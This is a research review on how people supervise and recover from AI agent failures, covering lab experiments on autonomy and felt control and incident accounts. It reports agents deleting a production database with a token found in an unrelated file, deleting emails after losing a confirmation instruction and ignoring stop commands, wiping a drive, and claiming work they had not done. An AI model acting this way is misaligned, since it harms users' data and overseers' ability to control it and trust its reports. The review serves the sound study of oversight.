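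Ratings for partial and high autonomy did not differ. A curve that rises and then levels off fits that result as well as the inverted U that Müller and colleagues describe, which peaks at partial autonomy. Participants' comments suggested that once an agent had some autonomy, collaboration and humanlike cues mattered more than additional autonomy.

The experiment varied autonomy and measured perceptions, but it did not measure recovery. The results suggest that designers could change how much an AI feels like a colleague without changing what it is allowed to do. Such a change would affect recovery if people check a colleague's work differently from a tool's output.

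### The same errors under different labels

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with managers in human resources and finance. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, and 813 gave usable responses in the experiment that followed. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but some were told that the documents had been drafted with an AI tool. Others were told that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or Alex, a human employee.

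The experiment inserted failures and varied the label while keeping autonomy constant. In every version, the drafts waited for the manager's review, as they would at the consent step. Even under the tool label, managers caught only about 41% of the errors.

Across the whole sample, the AI employee label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, 23% of those surveyed:

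| Outcome in that subgroup | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7 points |
| Managers who asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

The widely repeated figure of 16% comes from a fall of 0.07 in the accuracy score, which counts both missed errors and false alarms. Some accounts do not mention that the effect was limited to a subgroup. BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, although most managers showed no such effect. Krass does state in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the overall differences were not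 significant.

If the subgroup made up the same share of managers in the experiment as in the survey, only about 60 of its members saw each label. The researchers did not decide which companies put AI agents on their charts, so these managers may differ from the rest in other ways. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did. The evidence that the label affected this subgroup differently was strongest for requesting another reviewer (p < .01), weaker for accuracy (p < .05) and weakest for responsibility (p < .10).

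In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the effect with the example of a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to blame Steve. The tool label also described the manager as having used the AI, while the employee label described ALEX-3 as having done the drafting, so the two versions differed in who had done the work as well as in what the AI was called.

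Managers who check less carefully could make up for it by asking for a second reviewer. Suppose that reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors. When the AI is labeled a tool, managers catch 37% of the errors themselves and half of them ask for a second review, so the two reviews together catch about 49% (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37). When it is labeled an employee, managers catch 30% but 72% ask for a second review, and the total is also about 49% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37). The company would need 22 more second reviews per 100 managers to reach that total. If the second reviewer also thinks of the draft as ALEX-3's work and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total under the employee label falls to about 45%.

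## How much control people feel they have

People decide when to check an AI and when to step in partly by how much control they feel they have. If they overestimate their control, they may see little reason to check, and may leave a failure alone while it is still easy to fix.

Psychologists have mostly studied the sense of agency, which is related to perceived control but narrower. It is the feeling of causing an event through one's own actions. A navigator who approves the turn towards the dam may feel that they caused it without feeling able to reverse it.

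### Two ways of measuring the sense of agency

The direct way to measure how much control people feel is to ask them, after they act, to rate how much they caused the result or how much control they had over it, for example on a scale from 1 to 7.

The indirect method uses temporal binding, also called intentional binding. In 2002, Haggard and colleagues reported that people who deliberately produce an effect judge their action and the effect to be closer together in time than they were. In a typical test, a person presses a key, hears a tone a moment later, and then holds down another key for as long as the delay seemed to last. If the real delay is 1,000 milliseconds, someone who caused the tone might hold the key for 850 milliseconds, and someone who only watched a computer cause it might hold it for 1,050. The 200-millisecond difference is the binding effect.

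Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) explain in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* why researchers want both ratings and binding. People have an unreflective feeling of agency while they act, and afterwards they judge what they caused. Ratings record the judgement, and binding is supposed to capture the feeling.

### Felt agency as automation rises

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied both measures to a simulated autopilot. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised an aircraft and changed its heading when another aircraft blocked the way. The system always detected the conflict, but it did more of the remaining work at each level:

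| Closest step | Who chose the new heading | Who dialled it in | Who engaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Person | Person | Person |
| Advisory | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Consent | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full autonomy | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

After each conflict, participants estimated the delay between engaging the heading and learning whether it had worked. After nine conflicts at one level of automation, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, participants gave lower ratings and longer delay estimates (all p < .01), which both suggest a weaker sense of agency.

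The first three levels are the most useful to compare because participants pressed the same button and judged the same delay in each. Their sense of agency still fell, apparently because they had done less of the choosing and dialling beforehand. A navigator who approves the AI pilot's turns may therefore have less sense of causing them than one who follows its advice by hand, although both can prevent a wrong turn. The drop at full autonomy is harder to interpret because participants pressed no button and instead judged the delay from a light and a sound.

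These participants were right to feel less agency, since they were doing less. The experiment didn't test whether people who felt less agency also controlled the aircraft worse. Berberian and colleagues left that question for later research.

#### A fall that was not steady

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found a different pattern when people operated a machine continuously. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar, while a computer secretly removed part of their error:

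distance shown on screen = (1 − level of automation) × participant's actual distance from the centre

Two groups of 30 people rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt they had over a cursor. At 33% automation, a participant who was actually 90 pixels from the centre saw the cursor 60 pixels from it. At 100%, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever the participant did.

People rated their sense of control higher at 33% automation than under manual control. Their ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those under manual control, and were lower only at 95% and 100%. Their ratings of their own performance generally kept rising with automation, even when the computer was doing nearly all the work.

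The result at 90% shows that felt control can differ greatly from actual control. By the formula, a joystick movement that would have shifted the cursor by 100 pixels under manual control shifted it by only 10, yet participants did not report a significant loss of control.

Ueda and colleagues suggest that letting operators contribute a little may be enough to maintain their sense of agency, and that this could help prevent them from falling out of the loop. Following that advice would be risky when designing for recovery. If the navigator's joystick had a tenth of its normal effect, they might feel that they were flying the drone until they tried to turn it away from the dam. The computer in this experiment always helped correctly, so participants never had to correct it and discover how little influence they had.

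They also didn't know that the computer was helping. However, Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which assistance raised people's sense of agency even after the researchers had told them about it.

Continuous operation doesn't always preserve the feeling, though. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The software blended two commands:

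arm's movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

As α rose from 0 (the person steers) to 1 (the robot steers), people performed the task better but rated their agency lower. Ueda and colleagues' result likely differed in part because their cursor went roughly where participants wanted, whereas someone who pushed the joystick left in this study might see the robot arm move forward. Collier and colleagues' participants had also learned about the assistance during training, which could explain part of the difference. Collier and colleagues propose continuously estimating lost agency from the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement.

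If people's sense of agency depends on whether results match their intentions, an AI teammate that usually does what they want could preserve it even at a high level of autonomy. That feeling would then be least useful in a silent failure, when the result still looks like what they asked for.

### When ratings and binding disagree

Ratings and binding moved together in Berberian and colleagues' experiment, but in opposite directions in the two online experiments in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026). Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. They sometimes worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a program that could also stop the circle. The researchers analysed only the trials on which participants stopped the circle themselves.

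| | Alone | With Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|
| Control rating, first experiment (1 to 100) | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Control rating, second experiment | 71.6 | 62.0 |
| Reproduced delay ÷ real delay, first experiment | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Reproduced delay ÷ real delay, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.84 |

People said they had less control with Bobby than alone, yet they judged the action and its effect to be closer together in time, which should indicate a greater sense of agency. Their actual ability to stop the circle was the same with or without Bobby. In the second experiment, when Bobby only watched, neither reported control nor judged timing differed significantly from working alone.

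The fall in ratings is well supported, but the evidence for stronger binding is weaker. Even after combining the experiments, the data were only about three times as likely if the effect was real as if it was not. Le and colleagues suggest that binding rose because participants could now have left the work to Bobby, which made stopping the circle more of a decision. The ratings may instead reflect how people divide responsibility when someone else could have acted.

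Didion and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In their experiments, a person gave a computer an instruction, and the computer's action produced a further outcome. Binding appeared between the instruction and the computer's action but did not extend to the final outcome. People still judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. Someone who tells an AI agent to clear a folder might therefore have little feeling of causing the loss as it happens, but accept responsibility for the missing files afterwards.

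Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, tested whether people with stronger binding also gave higher ratings. Among 78 participants, binding did not correlate significantly with the ratings or with another indirect measure, the tendency to hear sounds as quieter when one has caused them. But the participants' own key presses triggered every tone they rated, so the ratings may have had little room to vary.

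This does not contradict Berberian and colleagues, who compared each person's results across four levels of automation. A measure can track changes within one person without showing which of two people feels more in control. Still, binding can't replace asking people about control when it rises as their ratings fall. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that binding can occur between a cause and its effect even when nobody acts intentionally, so it may track causation more than agency. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review of research on ageing and agency, argues that weak correlations don't invalidate either measure and recommends using both where possible.

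Ratings of agency are more relevant to recovery than binding is. People decide whether to stop an AI based on what they believe about the situation, and no one has shown that binding predicts whether they will intervene successfully. Ratings are also limited evidence, because none of these experiments required people to recover from an AI's failure.

### Confident programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared what people believed about their checking with the errors they caught. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom had realised only later that they had accepted work without evaluating it. One recalled that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

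Each participant completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent that edited the file directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code contained a silent defect but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing over their work. In the remaining two, the code failed those checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, question the agent and run their own tests. The instructions warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

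Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all its requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect.

| What the code was for | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
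| Building class registers | Dropped people from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Finding each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Ordering a waiting list | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Removing duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
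| Totalling members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Only one participant caught the defect in the class times, while half caught the duplicate tags, yet participants were slightly more confident about the class times. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they needed to check again.

#### Where the checking broke down

Most of the people who missed a defect had tried to check the code. The researchers traced what participants did, using their messages to the agent, tests and edits. Their counts divide the 43 misses as follows:

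| How far the participant got | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not in a way that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 39 of the 43 cases, the person did not notice the error, so a better undo button would not have helped. A participant could have caught the missing refunds, for example, by charging a member, refunding the same amount and checking whether the balance came to zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily have revealed the problem. The five people who produced the evidence but misread it resemble the students in Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule experiment who opened every necessary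 reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Participants who resolved a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the code after they found the defect, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would catch more errors. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks they resolved (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

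More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects, with rates of 16.7% for the six beginners, 39.1% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% for the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Dissanayake and colleagues report that the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, which is concerning if coding agents let people produce programs they could not check themselves.

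People had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked. They rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. Apparently, they could tell that they had checked more than usual, but not whether they had checked the right thing.

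#### A brief benefit from visible failure

Participants completed six tasks in two rounds of three and saw their results after the first round. In the second round, they resolved 51.4% of silent defects, up from 27.8%, but their average confidence on those tasks barely changed (4.17 to 4.09). Practice may have contributed to the improvement, and one participant said that the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

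Having just seen the agent fail may also have helped participants. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was significant (p = .046), but those 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants were about as likely to resolve silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same round as those that came after one.

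The result is also fragile. The study's overall rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14 resolved defects, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing defect was in the smaller group, the comparison would be 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, which is not significant by Fisher's exact test (p = .14). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, a navigator might check the AI pilot's next turn carefully after an obvious mistake, then relax as soon as that turn proves correct.

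#### How far the result extends

Misplaced confidence also occurs without coding agents. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 programmers judge AI-written assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

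Explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation, and led to less accurate judgements than good explanations did. An AI teammate that explains its actions badly could therefore leave people feeling more in control but less able to catch its mistakes.

Both studies measured confidence in a piece of work, which is not quite the same as feeling in control. Confidence and control are close in *Looks Fine to Me*, because participants could change anything in the file and only had to decide whether changes were needed. A programmer could still be confident in the code while feeling that the agent was in charge. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

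The agent had the same autonomy throughout the experiment, editing the file in the same way whether its code was correct, silently wrong or visibly wrong. The experiment therefore shows a gap between felt and actual control at one level of autonomy, but not whether that gap would have been smaller if the agent had only suggested changes or larger if it had also released the code.

### Whether the gap widens with autonomy

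Berberian and colleagues' result might suggest that the problem corrects itself, since people feel less agency as automation rises. But the gap depends on how fast actual control falls too. One way to define it is:

gap = average chance of recovery that people expect − share who actually recover

Suppose people using an advisory AI expect to recover from 80% of its failures but recover from only 70%. With a fully autonomous AI, they expect to recover from 60% but recover from only 20%. They feel less in control with the fully autonomous AI, yet they overestimate their ability to recover by 40 percentage points instead of 10.

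Wang and colleagues describe how agents with more autonomy can carry an error through several steps without exposing it to the user. People would then lose actual control without any sign that they had. Users can't count the failures they missed, so asking them how noticeable an agent's failures are can't settle whether this happens.

A direct test would randomly assign people to an advisory, consent, veto or fully autonomous version of the same AI, then insert the same silent failure at the same point. Everyone would need the same information and a working way to stop the AI and undo its actions. Before learning about the failure, participants would estimate their chance of catching and repairing one. Researchers would compare those estimates with how many people noticed the failure, stopped it and repaired the damage. Since the question could prompt people to check, some participants should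 answer it only after finishing the task.

Only the first AI failure each person faces would be a fair test, so the experiment would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the recovery rate from 50% to 30% between two levels of autonomy, researchers would need about 90 people at each of four levels, or 360 in all.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closest. In that study, 248 people used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent planned each task and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither.

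People were most confident when the agent did everything. Taking part in planning made them less confident in the plan, and taking part in execution made them less confident in the execution. Yet full automation was no more accurate, with correct results in 54% of tasks compared with 56% when people took part in both stages. Taking part also didn't make people better at knowing when to trust the result.

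One task required two currency exchanges, but the agent's plan combined them in a single step, so the agent made only one. Under full automation, 89% of participants trusted that plan, and the result was wrong every time. Even among people who could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% got a correct result. In another task, the agent often chose a travel itinerary that broke the user's requirements. Having people approve each action raised the success rate from around 5% to a little over 20%, but most still let the error through. In a third task, the agent's plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and letting people edit it led to fewer correct results.

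These findings are consistent with a gap that widens as autonomy rises, but they don't establish one. He and colleagues measured confidence and trust, not how much control people felt they had. Some of the loss of confidence may have come from editing and approving, which participants found demanding. The study also gave people in the fully automated group no way to intervene, so they had no actual control. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) has the same limitation. It compared an agent that needed approval for every message, one that asked only about sensitive information, and one that sent everything itself, but people using the third could only watch.

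The experiment with licensed nuclear crews did vary automation while leaving operators able to act, and its results point the other way. With more automation, the operators' own ratings got worse, but their measured performance did not. These operators had years of training and could find the fault in the plant, whereas He and colleagues' participants were members of the public looking at plausible plans from an unfamiliar agent.

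## What happens when deployed AI agents fail

People already use AI agents at every level of autonomy, and some of the failures have reached the news. These cases involve unscripted agents and real losses. But no one assigned the users to a level of autonomy, and the news rarely covers failures that someone quietly fixes.

### Counting 695 publicised failures

Wang and colleagues took their incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 entries in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, entries tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They checked the resulting 950 candidates against the original news reports and dropped 255, including those where the system wasn't an agent or hadn't caused harm.

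To estimate how many incidents the search had missed, they examined 280 of the 2,775 entries it had passed over and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones. All 23 fit the existing categories.

The researchers coded an incident as low autonomy if a person directed or took part in the work and was involved in each contribution the AI made, as in a chatbot conversation. They coded it as high autonomy if the agent took the lead and the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. Two of the researchers separately coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

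Four of their 12 categories concern recovery. An incident can belong to more than one.

| What broke down | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop the AI or hand over to a person, and this failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
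| Nobody could undo the damage or put it right | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Wang and colleagues warn that these are counts of publicised cases, not rates of failure, and they draw no conclusions from the differences between them. Suppose two agents each fail 1,000 times, and users stop 950 of one agent's failures and 500 of the other's. If newspapers cover only the failures that nobody stopped, every published case about either agent will end badly. Without knowing the total number of failures, a reader can't tell which agent was easier to stop.

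The largest difference in the table, 6 against 54, also follows partly from the definitions, because a person who takes part in every step nearly always has a chance to intervene. The few exceptions included systems that published straight to an audience, such as an Apple feature that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. The counts fit the argument that more autonomy leaves people less time to intervene, but they are weak evidence of how much less.

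The lower share of undetected errors at high autonomy isn't reassuring either, because a database can't include errors that nobody ever notices. Undetected errors can spread widely before someone finds them. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote an access check that blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. In a case at low autonomy, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented academic references, which an academic outside the firm found after publication.

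The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones come from the later years. Some of the differences between the two columns may therefore be due to when the systems were built.

### A deletion too fast to stop

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, the company that hosted the data.

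The agent used an access token that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. With a single command, the agent deleted the live data and the backups stored in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask anyone to confirm it.

No supervisor could have noticed, understood and stopped the deletion in that time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would have been soon enough if the volume had been deleted through Railway's dashboard. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, reports that a dashboard deletion took effect only after 48 hours and the customer could cancel it until then, but that a deletion was immediate when a program sent the instruction directly.

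With a 48-hour window instead of a nine-second one, the company would have kept its database even if the agent had made the same mistake and Crane had reacted in the same way. Eleven days before this incident, another customer had lost a volume through immediate deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that the recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

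Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Only Railway, the hosting company, could recover all the data, and it did so after customers had arrived to collect cars that the firms had no record of renting to them.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The language model wrote this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. But the rules did exist, and they did not prevent the deletion.

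### Stop commands that had no effect

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars, began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She had time to intervene but no working way to do so from where she was.

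Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well for weeks and won her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was far larger, which triggered compaction. In compaction, the software replaces the earlier parts of an agent's record of its work with a summary when the record outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once. Dataconomy reports that compaction removed her instruction to wait for confirmation.

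The agent had in effect moved from consent to full autonomy without anyone choosing the change or telling Yue. She had good reason to believe that nothing would happen without her approval, so her perceived control stayed high even after she had lost actual control.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots that show Yue ordering the agent to stop after she saw it deleting her emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. Wang and colleagues report that she had to end the process at the computer where the agent was running, and by then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails.

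Her orders to stop went through the same chat as her original instruction, so the agent received them as more messages to process. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation. In one case, a German man's Alexa speaker started playing loud music at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't turn it off from his phone, and it stopped only when police entered the flat and unplugged it. The researchers coded that incident as low autonomy, along with 25 of the 42 failed stops, so high autonomy is not the only cause of such failures.

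*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people need four things to oversee an agent: knowledge of what it can do, sight of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. Yue knew more about AI than almost any other user and could see what was happening, but this didn't save the emails because Yue had no control over the agent.

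### A drive that nobody could restore

In November 2025, a photographer in Greece was using Google's coding agent Antigravity to make a program that would sort his photos into folders according to his ratings. He was not a developer, as OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) notes. When the agent set out to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files, it ran the following command, which the AI Incident Database records:

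`rmdir /s /q d:\`

Here `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` suppresses the request for confirmation. The command should have named one folder in the project, but it named `d:\`, the top level of the drive, so it deleted everything. A news report stored in the AI Incident Database attributes the deletion to an error in how the agent handled the folder's address, but that diagnosis comes from the agent's reading of its own logs.

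Files deleted in this way don't go to the Recycle Bin, and the photographer's attempts to recover them largely failed. PocketOS got its data back because its hosting company could still recover it, but a person with one copy of their photos on one drive has no hosting company to do this. Wang and colleagues note that, in general, people can undo an action only if it leaves intact what they need to reverse it.

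According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the agent was in "Turbo mode", which let it run commands without checking with the user. A consent step would have shown the photographer the command before it ran, but that might not have helped, because someone who doesn't program has little reason to know that `d:\` means the whole drive.

Backups also can't repair harm to other people. In another incident that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent testing what it could do with a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user. The user asked the agent to reverse the removal, but it couldn't restore the member's place.

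### A driver who had stopped supervising

Supervision can lapse long before anything goes wrong. In 2016, a Tesla driver died when his car drove under a truck crossing the highway. The car's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

He had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. Wang and colleagues interpret his inattention as a habit that formed while the system kept working as he expected, as theories of complacency predict. One crash can't establish that, especially since hands on the wheel are only a rough sign of attention. There is also no comparison with drivers who had the same habit and still saw a truck in time. But the case does show that even 13 warnings can fail, and that an operator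 can be out of the loop for most of an hour with no visible consequence until the last few seconds.

### The failures that users expect to miss

The failures people complain about online are more ordinary than those in the news. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them written by people who build agents or use them for programming. They used a language model to find cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. It found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds.

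The most common failure, at 15.4% of the total, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of failures and departed from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan, in 11.5%. In another 10.3%, the agent reported doing something it had not done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. Users can easily miss this kind of failure because the agent has told them the work is complete.

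Users also complained more than three times as often about agents that took important steps without asking (276 cases) as about agents that asked when they didn't need to (81). These numbers don't measure how often either happens, because people choose what to post about and the language model missed about a third of the failures in a sample the researchers labelled by hand. Mittal and colleagues used the posts only to find out what kinds of failure exist.

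They then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios about five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Failures rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, p = .002). Participants rated bypassing a security control as the most serious failure, at 4.24, and expected it to be among the harder ones to notice.

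If those expectations are right, people's everyday checks will tend to catch the failures that matter least. The survey can't confirm this, because participants rated a failure that the researchers had just described to them, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Some may also have judged a failure to be serious because it seemed hard to see.

People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as about half a point easier to notice, and as less serious, than people who only thought it could happen. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the difference in noticing could also arise because the experienced group includes only people who noticed at least one such failure.

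Memory also limits what users can report. Before they saw any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this type. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, though 13 of the 16 people who later rated it found it familiar. The most common longer-term remedy participants proposed was to give the agent better instructions (36% of such remedies), but Yue's instruction was already clear before compaction removed it.

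### Who catches the errors when a team works well

News reports and complaints contain little about failures that people put right. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) could study these failures in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* because they kept every message from three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist directed a team of AI agents for more than 50 hours as they mapped the structure of tiny crystals with an X-ray beam. A lead agent passed work to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots.

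An AI system then went through the messages and traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that someone caught | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Errors the scientist introduced | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Errors the scientist caught | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Errors the lead agent caught | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Errors the specialist agents caught | 29 | 82 | 48 |
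| Fixes the scientist reported | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scientist caught 57 of the 392 errors, or about 15%. The agents caught most of the rest by reading code and logs, and they often corrected themselves. They also caught some of the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

The scientist tended to notice errors that were visible in the results. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed that this was set. But the live plot showed every measurement on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The setting was correct, but another part of the program wasn't using it. The scientist also saw that the analysis had assigned directions to crystals at points where the data contained no valid signal.

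Once the scientist pointed out a problem, the agents diagnosed and fixed it. Recovery therefore depended on the scientist knowing what the results should look like and on the agents responding to correction. This approach fails at the first attempt to intervene if an agent does not respond, as Yue's did not. As a fallback, the scientist could have cut the agents off from the instrument by closing one connecting program.

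Of the errors that someone caught, the scientist caught 15%. The scientist's chance of noticing an error is unknown, because no one knows how many errors the whole team missed. The tracing is also imperfect. A human annotator who checked samples of it fully confirmed between 62% and 86% of the sequences. The study covered one scientist and one instrument and didn't deliberately vary autonomy, so it can't show whether a person would catch fewer errors if the agents did more alone. It does provide a rare count of successful recoveries, and in most of them the AI found its own team's mistakes.

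### How often people approve and interrupt

Developers can see how people supervise agents even when nothing goes wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Blockchain News reports that new users let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But it also reports that the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

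Anthropic infers that as people gain experience, they stop reviewing every action and instead let the agent work, stepping in when necessary. This would be a shift from consent towards full autonomy with human monitoring. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Users may interrupt an agent more often without being more vigilant. Once they turn off approval requests, they can object to a bad action only by interrupting, whereas before they could reject it when the agent asked. Anthropic notes that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste (in the study as reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026). The figures also don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

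Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with these requests turned off entirely.

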